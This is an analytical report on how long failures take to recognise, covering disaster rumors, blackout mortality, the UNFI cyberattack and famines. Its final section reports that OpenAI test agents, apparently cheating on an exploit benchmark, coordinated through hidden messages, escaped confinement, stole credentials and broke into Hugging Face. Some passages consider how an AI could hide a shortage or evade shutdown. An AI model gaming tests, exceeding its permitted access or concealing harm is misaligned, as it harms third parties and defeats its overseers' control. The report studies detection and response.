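Officials also spent time answering rumors. After local leaders met on October 2 to discuss damage and rescue work in Rutherford County, posts claimed the leaders had secretly planned to seize land and mine it for lithium. The county sheriff spent days denying this and similar stories. Losing that time matters more in a small county than in a state agency with a press office, but nobody has published an estimate of what he would otherwise have done with it.

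Another rumor was that 163 schoolchildren were missing in Mitchell County, where phone service had failed and families were hard to reach. Mahoning Matters quotes the chair of the school board, who said two weeks after the storm that the county had accounted for every child. A rumor like this could send search teams to the wrong place, but there is no record that this one did.

### Radios, roads and staff shortages

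The fullest account of North Carolina's response is *Hurricane Helene After Action Review*, which Sutton and Arzamarski wrote for the McChrystal Group, a consulting firm the state hired to review it. The report drew on 65 interviews and an online survey of emergency responders in late 2024. The firm sent the survey to 100 people and 85% answered. Of those, 43%, or about 37 people, agreed that false information had harmed the response. They were judging whether there was any harm, not how many hours were lost.

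The review does say that unverified reports about particular incidents or needs led officials to send scarce resources to the wrong places. It gives no examples or numbers, and it describes several other causes of delay in more detail:

- Radio traffic overwhelmed the state's emergency network, and several county managers waited more than an hour to send or request information. Some satellite equipment arrived days into the blackout.
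- Search teams recorded their work in two separate systems and had no shared list of missing people. Some checked the same homes three or four times.
- Requests for supplies were nearly ten times as numerous as in earlier disasters, and the software sometimes marked a request as fulfilled when the goods were late or had gone elsewhere.
- Floods cut both the main and alternate delivery routes, and the state had not stored enough supplies in the west beforehand.
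- The state and counties did not have enough trained staff to work around the clock.

The software's false delivery notices were also noise, and could mislead a county manager more than a post about lithium could, because they appeared in the system managers used to decide what to request next. Rumors added to this confusion inside the response, which would have existed without them.

Checking information also takes time. One responder complained that the regional center had too few staff and that its "hyper-focus on complete, verified data" made the shortage worse. Many convincing false requests could also slow relief, even if officials rejected every one, because the same few people would have to check them along with the genuine ones. Sutton and Arzamarski recommend creating a dedicated team to verify requests and training local managers to work without communications for up to 72 hours.

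E&E News' *North Carolina blames itself, not FEMA, for Hurricane Helene failures* emphasizes the staffing shortages and notes that the review never mentions FEMA, so the review cannot show how much the October pause hurt relief. But the firm that conducted it asked responders directly about disinformation and still traced most of the specific delays to equipment, roads, procedures and staffing.

### False reports of violence after Hurricane Katrina

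In New Orleans in 2005, false reports affected relief much earlier in the disaster, while people were still waiting for rescue. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city on August 29, and tens of thousands of people took shelter in the Superdome stadium and the convention center. News reports described murders, rapes and snipers firing at helicopters. The mayor and the police chief repeated some of these stories on national television.

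A US House committee investigated the response to Hurricane Katrina and published *A Failure of Initiative* in 2006. The committee found evidence for few of the reports of violence. Some of the gunfire had come from trapped people trying to attract the attention of rescuers in helicopters. The committee concluded that the exaggerated coverage delayed relief by scaring away truck and bus drivers and by tying up more resources in security.

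The delay at the convention center gives a rough idea of how much time was lost. The National Guard secured the building on September 2, after people had waited there for days with little food or water. Lieutenant General Steven Blum, who headed the National Guard Bureau, told reporters the next day that commanders had waited until they had an overwhelming force. About 1,000 military police went in and met no opposition. Fear of violence explains some of the delay, but the troops also had to reach a flooded city, and the committee found real lawlessness and a collapse of local policing. The false reports could have delayed relief by many hours or by a day or more, but no one has separated their effect from that of the other causes.

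These reports delayed help even though everyone knew New Orleans was in trouble, because drivers and commanders feared for their own safety. The reports also came from journalists and city leaders, whom relief workers were more likely to believe than an anonymous account. FEMA's pause after Helene followed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

### Disaster rumors since Helene

Later research still provides little evidence of how many hours rumors delayed relief. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, published after the US government cut disaster agency staff in 2025, cites a review of recent studies that found false information had often misdirected resources and overwhelmed emergency services. It also cites a federal study of a 2017 flood in California, in which an inaccurate map on Twitter caused an unnecessary mass evacuation.

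Grist argues that the problem of rumors is worse than ever because social media companies have largely given up moderating posts, generative AI has changed how people look for information, and agencies have fewer people to respond. Corrections can also reach far fewer people than the original rumor. After the 2023 fires on Maui, an Instagram user posted an old photograph of an oil refinery as evidence of an attack, and apologized a few days later. Another account's video using her original post received 432,000 views, more than 40 times as many as her apology.

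Criswell called the rumors about Helene the worst she had ever seen, but Aaron Clark-Ginsburg, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, told Governing that disasters might now produce more misinformation or people might only be noticing it more. He also could not say whether AI-generated images had helped false stories spread.

### Deaths without power or medical care

Researchers have not directly measured how much harm people would suffer if false reports delayed relief by a day, but they have estimated how many people die when electricity or medical care is unavailable. Most of these estimates count *excess deaths*, those above the number expected for the time of year. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

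| Event | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, September 20 to December 31, 2017 | Same months of 2016 | 4,645 more deaths (793 to 8,498) |
| New York blackout, August 14–15, 2003 | Deaths expected for the season and weather | Accidental deaths up 122% (28% to 287%); deaths from disease up 25% (12% to 41%) |
| Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, 2017 | Homes that kept their power | Odds of death within 7 days up 24% (5% to 47%) |
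| Spain, three days from April 28, 2025 | Deaths expected from past years | 147 more deaths (−35 to 330) |

The Puerto Rican estimate comes from Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. In early 2018 they surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members and asked who had died in 2017. Eighteen people had died before the hurricane and 38 in the 102 days after it. The annual death rate after the storm was therefore

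38 / ((9,522 − 18) × 102 / 365) = 0.0143

or 14.3 per 1,000 people, 62% higher than in the same months of 2016. At the 2016 rate, the sample would have had about 23 deaths, so an estimate of thousands for the whole island depends on about 15 extra deaths. That is why the interval is so wide.

The survey also missed people who lived alone and died, since nobody was left to answer. Adjusting for this raised the estimate to 5,740 (1,506 to 9,889). Later counts were lower. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* found 1,650 more death certificates in about six months than in the same period a year earlier, without correcting for the many people who had left the island. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* gives a more recent toll of 2,975. Both fall inside the survey's interval, but they suggest 4,645 is too high. The government's first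 count, 64, was far too low.

The households went without electricity for an average of 84 days, and 31% reported a problem with medical care, most often that they could not get medicine. Relatives blamed delayed or interrupted care for about a third of the deaths after the storm, or about 13 people in the sample. Such disruptions could therefore explain most of the roughly 15 extra deaths, but Kishore and colleagues could not check the relatives' explanations against medical records.

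Spread evenly, 4,645 deaths in 102 days would be about 46 a day, with a range from 8 to 83. This average doesn't measure how many deaths one more day without relief would cause, because the hurricane had also destroyed roads, homes and water supplies, and patients who can manage for three days without medicine may die after three weeks.

The New York blackout is closer to a test of power loss alone, because there was no storm. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 excess deaths, using a statistical model of the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005 that accounted for weather, season and long-term trends. They also found that the risk remained higher for the rest of the month, so the blackout had not merely killed people who would have died within a few days anyway. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists their possible explanations, including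 stairs that frail people had to climb when elevators stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. The model cannot separate the deaths by these reasons. It also covers one blackout in one city, and its interval for accidental deaths is wide because a city has few of them in two days.

*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home* has a different advantage, since it compares residents whose homes lost power with residents whose homes kept it during the same hurricane. The homes that lost power may also have been in places the storm hit harder, which could explain part of the difference in deaths and hospitalizations.

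*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) could not rule out that total deaths in Spain stayed normal during the blackout. The increase was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, with 94 excess deaths (63 to 125). *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (2026) attributes about 160 deaths to the blackout beyond the seven that Spain had confirmed. Most appeared in the records one or two days later, either because people died after the power came back or because officials registered the deaths late.

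If the central estimates are right, New York's death rate from its outage was more than three times Spain's. Heat, tall buildings and the longer outage may all have contributed. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that an outage in the Tokyo area had little effect on deaths, so even a large outage does not always raise deaths measurably.

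## How long food-supply failures go unrecognized

A food supply can fail overnight, as when a distributor's computers go down, or over many months, as when harvests shrink and villages run out of grain one after another. Overnight failures are hard to hide. When a cyberattack hit the American distributor United Natural Foods (UNFI) in June 2025, shelves were emptying within a week. During China's famine of 1959–61, the government did not respond systematically until a large share of the victims had died. In Somalia, experts first warned of drought in August 2010, eleven months before the UN declared famine, and help still came late.

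### UNFI's missing deliveries

UNFI, a wholesaler, buys from about 11,000 suppliers and delivers to more than 30,000 shops and other customers in the United States and Canada, including the supermarket chain Whole Foods. On June 5, 2025, it discovered unauthorized activity on its computer systems, and the next day it took them offline to contain the intrusion. The company knew right away that its deliveries had failed, because its own staff had switched off the systems that handled them.

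| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 5 | UNFI discovers the intrusion |
| June 6 | It takes its ordering systems offline |
| June 9 | It discloses the incident in a securities filing |
| June 12 | The press is reporting bare shelves |
| June 16 | Electronic ordering works again |
| June 26 | Core systems work again, and UNFI files a second disclosure |
| July 16 | UNFI publishes an estimate of its losses |

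UNFI's *United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call* (2025), a conference call with investors, gives the dates when the systems came back. The public learned of the attack from a securities filing four days after the company did, but shop managers could tell without the filing that a truck had not come. Fortune (2025) covered the bare shelves a week after the discovery, and The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income* mentions local news pictures of them.

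UNFI took longer to judge the financial damage. The official record of its June 26 *Form 8-K* (2025) dates the reported event to June 21. That was probably the day the company concluded that its losses would matter to investors, 16 days after it found the intruder.

The attack caused a partial shortage. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it interrupted supplies to shops across the United States and that UNFI switched to processing orders by hand. UNFI's *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* (2025) estimates the lost sales at $350 million to $400 million, or four to five days of normal sales. If all of those losses fell between June 6 and June 26, they amounted to 20 to 23% of normal sales for the period. On the whole, customers were still getting most of their food, though some shops must have done much worse than average.

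UNFI expected to lose $65 million to $75 million before tax from the attack. Of this, $40 million to $50 million came from lost sales, about $20 million from overtime, spoiled food and other costs of working by hand, and about $5 million from outside experts. A year later, UNFI made a quarterly profit of $35 million, compared with a loss of $87 million in the quarter of the attack (The Shelby Report, 2026). The attack caused only part of that loss, because UNFI had also paid to end a large supply contract.

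On the July call, chief executive Sandy Douglas said the company had learned from the attacker's "characteristics" but did not name the attacker. As in the blackouts, service recovered without public attribution.

### How much food shops and warehouses hold

A company's average stock, measured in days, is the value of its inventory divided by the cost of the goods it sells in a day. In its annual report, UNFI (2025) puts the cost of goods sold over 52 weeks at $27,562 million. A later quarterly report by UNFI (2025) gives its inventory on August 2 as $2,095 million. That makes

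2,095 / (27,562 / 364) ≈ 28 days

This average combines goods that can sit in a warehouse for months, such as vitamins and canned soup, with perishables such as milk and salad. It probably also understates the stock a little, because the company's accounting method values some goods at older, lower prices.

Four weeks of food in the warehouses did not keep shelves full in June, because UNFI could not process orders at its usual speed. Stock protects shoppers only if it has already passed the point where supply failed, which in this case meant the food already in shops. Shops hold far less than wholesalers. Many supermarkets get fresh food every day or every few days and have little room to store more than they expect to sell before the next delivery.

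Suppose a shop has 250 cartons of milk and sells 100 a day. If deliveries stop, the milk runs out in two and a half days, or in a day and a quarter if a rumor of shortage doubles sales. False reports of a shortage would therefore expose a real break in supply sooner. To hide the break, an AI would have to claim that deliveries were normal, even to store managers who could see that none had arrived.

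In June 2025, a distant official who saw only pictures of empty shelves could not tell whether the shortage affected one town or the whole country, and fabricated pictures from other towns would have made this harder. But UNFI knew which orders it had failed to fill, and each of its customers knew what had not arrived, so nobody could have silenced all of them with false posts.

### The Chinese famine of 1959–61

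In 1958 China's leaders began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialize the country and collectivize its farms. Villagers stored their grain communally and ate in communal kitchens. The government banned private stores of grain and kept villagers from moving away, so when a kitchen ran out of food, they could neither buy more nor leave.

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million deaths by the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million by Judith Banister and 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter. The range is wide partly because the government played down the deaths afterwards, and partly because researchers have to estimate how many people would have died in normal years. The famine also left evidence that nobody could easily falsify at the time. The 1990 census counted fewer people born just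 before and during the famine than the long-term trend predicts, and the shortfall varies by county.

After each autumn harvest, the government took grain from the villages to feed the cities, pay for imports and fill its reserves. It set the amount in advance, by estimating the coming harvest from past ones and subtracting what it thought the village needed for food and seed. If the harvest disappointed, it took the same amount anyway. The grain left in the village was therefore

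K = H − (T − N) = N − (T − H)

where H is the actual harvest, T the harvest the government expected and N the village's needs. Every kilogram by which T exceeded H came out of what the villagers needed. The table uses invented numbers, in kilograms per person, for regions that each need 250. The actual harvest in the first two rows is 15% below the expected one, the size of the national fall in 1959.

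| Region | Expected harvest | Government takes | Actual harvest | Left in the village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor soil | 300 | 50 | 255 | 205 |
| Good soil | 400 | 150 | 340 | 190 |
| Good soil, with the expected harvest inflated by 10% | 440 | 190 | 340 | 150 |

Local officials had strong reasons to overstate their harvests, because the campaign rewarded records and punished doubters. When the government believed these claims, it expected more and took more. The share of the harvest it took rose by 24% in 1958 and by another 28% in 1959.

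But as the second row shows, villages could starve even when nobody lied. In the late 1950s the government often needed more than a year to count a harvest accurately, so it based its targets on harvests from two or more years earlier. Meng and colleagues think these rigid targets explain 32 to 43% of the deaths. Their main evidence is that, during the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, which happened in no other years they studied. Rigid targets would produce this pattern, because good farmland lost more grain in absolute terms while the government's demands stayed the same.

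They also calculate that the countryside as a whole had enough food. After the government took its share in 1959, rural people still had an average of 2,329 calories a day, more than the 1,871 the researchers consider enough for heavy labor and healthy children. The calculation relies on official production figures, but the government corrected these after Mao's death, when it had less reason to make his policies look good. Millions starved because some villages kept far less than the average.

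It is less certain how many deaths false reports caused. The central government accused local officials of misleading it, but it had an interest in shifting the blame. The economists Kung and Chen attribute about 16% of the deaths to political zeal, which led provincial leaders to take more grain. Meng and colleagues compared provinces using several signs of zeal, such as the size of earlier political purges, and found that these explained much less of the difference in death rates than farm productivity did. Nobody can directly measure how much each official exaggerated, so false reports may have mattered more than these comparisons suggest.

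### Why the hunger stayed hidden

Villagers in China knew they were starving long before the government acted. Officials collected the grain in October and November 1959, local stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer, about eight months after taking the grain. It sent workers back to their villages, cut city rations and let families cook for themselves again. The next harvest was also poor, because the farmers were weak and had eaten their seed. In 1961 the government ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside and importing more.

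News of the hunger had to pass through the same officials who had promised record harvests. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who might have corrected them. Most villages had no telephone or telegraph, and reaching a remote one could take weeks. Mao and his followers disbelieved the reports of poor harvests that did get through. The government was also campaigning against peasants who hid grain, so a village that admitted a shortage risked being accused of hoarding.

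Top leaders had some warning. In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a letter to Mao, who dismissed him. After that, other officials had even less reason to report bad news. The eight months therefore include time when leaders could have known and chose not to listen, though historians still disagree about how much Mao understood. An AI that wanted to hide a famine would benefit as much from leaders' disbelief as from false figures, but that disbelief came from years of purges and fear, which a flood of false posts would not reproduce.

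### Sen's argument about a free press

The economist Amartya Sen contrasted China's famine with India, which had widespread hunger after independence in 1947 but no famine on anything like that scale. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because newspapers report where people are going hungry and the next election gives the government a reason to act. He quoted Mao, who admitted in 1962 that without democracy leaders could not know what was happening below them.

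Sen had lived through an example as a child. In 1943, famine spread in Bengal, then under British rule, while officials avoided the word "famine". In August the Calcutta newspaper *The Statesman* printed photographs of people dying in the streets, which made the famine much harder to deny in Delhi and London, and the government greatly expanded relief that autumn. By then people had been starving for months, even though many journalists worked nearby in Calcutta.

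Critics have found smaller famines that elections and newspapers did not prevent. In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), the political scientist Olivier Rubin examined Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and concluded that party politics sometimes made the response worse. Malawi had an elected government and critical newspapers, but official estimates of the cassava and sweet potato crops were much too high, so the government and its donors thought people had enough to eat.

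Alex de Waal, a researcher on famine, argues that a free press helps prevent famine only where people have already made famine a scandal that can bring down a government. Sen partly agreed. He and Jean Drèze pointed out that Indian newspapers covered sudden starvation well but gave little coverage to ordinary malnutrition, which killed more people over the years. It also isn't always clear what counts as a "substantial" famine or a "functioning" democracy, so Sen's defenders can dismiss apparent counterexamples too easily.

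Still, none of the critics' examples comes close to China's famine in size or in how long it stayed hidden. Sen's argument is convincing about concealment on that scale, but less convincing that a government that knows about hunger will act in time.

### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

Many warnings preceded Somalia's 2011 famine. FEWS NET, which the United States funds, and FSNAU, part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, monitored rainfall, prices and malnutrition there. ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity* counts 16 increasingly urgent warnings, beginning with a drought warning in August 2010. In March 2011, several agencies warned that famine was likely if the rains failed between April and June. The rains failed, and the UN declared famine in parts of southern Somalia on July 20.

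*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimated the excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* gives the study's estimate as 258,000 (range 244,000 to 273,000), including 133,000 children under five. A later study, *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*, cites a figure of about 256,000.

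UN and aid officials often say that about half of these people died before the declaration. The monthly figures make that plausible. FEWS NET (2013) estimates that deaths peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011. At that rate, nearly 80,000 people died from the start of May until the declaration, about 30% of the total. For the share to reach half, another 50,000 would need to have died between October and April, or about 7,000 a month, and deaths had started rising in late 2010.

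Famine declarations come late by design, because the criteria require that many people are already dying. Under the scale that the UN and its partners use, an area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day, which is 200 deaths a day in an area of a million people. Food sent only after a declaration therefore arrives too late to prevent many deaths.

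Donors had other reasons for sending little. Shinn (2013) notes that they gave southern Somalia little aid in 2010 and much of 2011, and that fighting blocked access to many areas. Al-Shabab, an Islamist armed group that had expelled several aid agencies, controlled much of the south. The group was also on the US list of terrorist organizations, so aid groups working there faced legal restrictions, according to the Charity & Security Network. Al-Shabab's spokesman denied the famine only after it was declared, so his denial can't explain the donors' earlier delay.

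Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, said the deaths had happened "like a drama without witnesses", according to UNHCR's *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*. He also said that "we could have done more before famine was declared". The second remark fits the record better. Monitors had detected the failure and had been publishing warnings for most of a year, but the governments and agencies with the money to prevent a famine did not act in time.

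### Sudan's rejected famine findings

The same scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), was disputed in Sudan. The army and a rival force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been at war there since April 2023. On August 1, 2024, the IPC's independent review committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near the city of El Fasher in Darfur. It added two more camps and parts of the Nuba Mountains that December, then El Fasher and the town of Kadugli in November 2025.

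Sudan's army-led government rejected the findings. The day before the December report came out, it suspended its participation in the IPC and accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty. Officials objected that the committee lacked recent malnutrition surveys, had not properly assessed the crops from a good rainy season, and could not collect reliable data in areas the RSF controlled.

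Some of these objections were fair. Fighting and restrictions on travel had left the committee without complete data, so it had to combine older surveys with information about food prices, fighting and blocked aid. But the evidence it had was consistent. In February 2024 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that a child was dying in Zamzam every two hours. That spring it screened more than 46,000 children there and found about 30% of them acutely malnourished. A good harvest elsewhere in the country did little for the camp because it was under siege.

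The government was also a party to the war, and had closed an important border crossing for aid from Chad in February 2024. Two weeks after the first famine finding, it agreed to reopen the crossing. It may have been responding to the finding or to months of diplomatic pressure, but the timing suggests that formal recognition can matter even when everyone involved already knows people are hungry.

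The review committee's evidence of famine in Zamzam is stronger than the government's objections, though it does not prove an exact number of deaths. Six months passed between the charity's warning and the committee's finding. Poor access explains much of that delay, and disagreement over incomplete data probably explains some of it.

### What separates months from days

| Failure | Early sign | Response | Time between them |
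|---|---|---|---|
| UNFI, 2025 | Intrusion found June 5 | Ordering by hand from June 6; electronic ordering back June 16 | 1 to 11 days |
| China, 1959–61 | Poor harvest, autumn 1959 | Summer 1960 | About 8 months |
| Somalia, 2010–11 | Drought warning, August 2010 | Famine declared July 20, 2011 | About 11 months |
| Zamzam, Sudan, 2024 | Charity's warning, February | Famine found August 1 | About 6 months |

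In China, the people reporting the harvest would suffer if it was bad, and the central government had no quick way to check their reports. UNFI's customers could check for themselves by comparing their orders with what came off the truck, and many could call another supplier. An AI that only flooded social networks would have no control over the records of orders or deliveries. An AI that kept the stock and delivery records for many companies could do more harm by falsifying them, but it would still have to explain why shelves were empty.

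The victims of the slow failures were also cut off. Chinese peasants could not leave their villages, fighting surrounded Zamzam, and aid workers could not reach much of southern Somalia. Shoppers in the United States could drive to another shop and post photographs of what they had seen. Disasters can knock out phone networks, as Hurricane Helene did, but usually only for days or weeks, and some people can still leave.

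Slow failures are also harder to recognize because they have no obvious first day. In Somalia's Bay region, the price of red sorghum rose by 240% in the year to June 2011. That is about 11% a month, and any one of those increases might have looked like the result of a bad season. People notice a missing truck the same morning, but a harvest that shrinks over several seasons would give an AI much more room to blame the weather or dispute the figures, particularly where monitors already lack data, as in Sudan.

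But in the longest delay in the table, donors were slow to help Somalia even though they had accurate warnings. Confusion had little to do with it, so false reports would have added little to the delay.

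## How long it took to trace the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents

To shut down an AI, somebody has to know which AI to stop, whereas engineers in Ukraine and Spain restored power without knowing who, if anyone, had cut it. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on July 20, nine days after the break-in began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it. It took that long even though nobody ran a campaign of false reports to hide the agents, and the agents had left records of their work on OpenAI's own servers.

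### What the agents did

An *AI agent* is a model that works on a task by running commands and using software, often for hours without supervision. In early July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it intended each agent to work alone. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 198 of the exercises have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

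The research groups METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages. These agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

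The agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face. Less than 13 hours after taking control of one of these, they had administrator access to several groups of servers, and they later copied four private collections of source code. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* puts their stay inside the company's network at about two and a half days. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, the full campaign, which also used other organizations' computers, involved about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

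Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how an automated program would score them, since many already believed their exercises were impossible. This explanation is probably better, because the researchers worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, though they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which made mistakes.

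The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off access. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators the researchers had identified. The researchers do not know why. OpenAI cannot have stopped them in response to the attack, because it did not yet know about it.

### Who held the evidence

The times in the table are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

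| Date | Event | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network | OpenAI |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face and several outside companies, each in part |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI | Hugging Face has its own logs and some of the agents' logs |
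| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected | Both, without comparing it |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | OpenAI |
| July 20 | The companies find that they are tracking the same stolen credentials | Both, now comparing it |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly says its models were responsible | Both |

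Hugging Face probably detected the attack on Monday, July 13. In its disclosure on Thursday, July 16, the company said it had detected the attack "earlier this week" and described the intruder moving through its systems over a weekend. It said it had changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed the company down.

By July 16 Hugging Face knew that an AI had carried out the attack, but not whose AI it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that somebody had either got around the safeguards of a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both explanations involved an attacker who had chosen the target, and the company did not mention that an AI developer might have lost track of its own test.

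Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and estimated that it did in hours what would usually take days. The blocked requests must have delayed them, though they did not say by how much. They also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base.

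OpenAI held much fuller records, including the agents' messages to each other and transcripts of their reasoning, in which the agents discussed the attack openly. But its staff had no reason to search those records for Hugging Face. When they read about the attack, they treated it as a supplier's problem and asked about OpenAI's own data. This was sensible, but it gave Hugging Face no evidence to compare with its own.

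Outsiders also had some of the evidence. The agents had kept stolen data and tools in public repositories on Hugging Face and in a storage account with another company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security company, that company's monitoring had automatically cataloged 544 files from two of the repositories. The files covered only about eight and a half hours of the attack, and collecting them was not enough to identify who had put them there.

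OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in the Organization 1 account, and contacted Hugging Face to have them canceled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI realized the two incidents were one. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the Organization 1 account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

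It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If it had the name by July 16, it might have traced the attack four days sooner by asking OpenAI directly. But the name alone would not have proved much, because an attacker can route traffic through somebody else's server. The credentials were better evidence because both companies had found the same ones independently.

There is no independent account of these last steps. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to events up to July 13 and excluded its own detection work, so the dates from July 17 onward rest mainly on OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI had little reason to invent a version in which it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's later timeline also lists OpenAI's test as the source.

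### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had seen related activity well before the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the improvised message system and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a day after agents first gained administrator control of the server, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

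That was two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had detected the activity and attributed it to its agents, but misjudged how serious it was. The agents kept working until they overloaded the server late on July 4. The next day staff discovered the administrator access, took the server offline and canceled the agents' credentials. They repaired the weaknesses they had found, and tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

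OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the messaging or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Keeping all tests like the June one off until OpenAI understood what the agents were doing would probably have prevented the attack. Stopping the June test alone probably would not have been enough, because the attack came from tests launched later.

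OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and at least nine days before the alert of July 19. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood, and no outside group has confirmed the result. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff must pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes.

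### Agents still active a week later

Hugging Face had locked the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI had not stopped them. On July 19, agents in new test runs were breaking into more of OpenAI's own research systems. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the server. The first agents had presumably finished by then, but the six days after the attack gave other agents a chance to build on their work.

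OpenAI's responders needed five hours and 34 minutes to go from the first alert that day to stopping the tests. The agents made a lot of progress in that time:

- By 14:43 they had stolen credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.
- By 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside the container that was supposed to confine them.
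- At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

In the early hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They then rebuilt the affected servers.

These figures give some idea of how much an AI that can act quickly inside its developer's network can gain from a few hours' delay. After the alert, the agents gained more access, including to security tools. OpenAI doesn't report that they used the monitoring credentials, and they were still trying to solve their exercises. One agent succeeded at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began. A system trying to avoid shutdown might have used the same access more harmfully.

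The July 19 alert also came from activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone after July 13, OpenAI would have had to learn of its role some other way. Hugging Face's public disclosure on July 16 had not led OpenAI to suspect its own agents by July 19.

OpenAI began stopping the tests before it knew about the link to Hugging Face, because it knew that its agents were attacking its own systems. If an AI runs on its developer's computers, then, tracing one misdeed to it may be enough to justify a shutdown, even if nobody has connected it with anything else it has done. For example, a developer might shut down an AI that had also caused a blackout hundreds of miles away, while the engineers there were still treating the blackout as a separate problem.

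### From finding the agents to stopping the model

A single AI model can run as thousands of agents at once, and a developer may keep several versions of it, so stopping one test leaves other copies running. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of research models mainly responsible for the attack and locked the files needed to run them. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and versions derived from it. It then found another, little-used version and shut it down on July 29.

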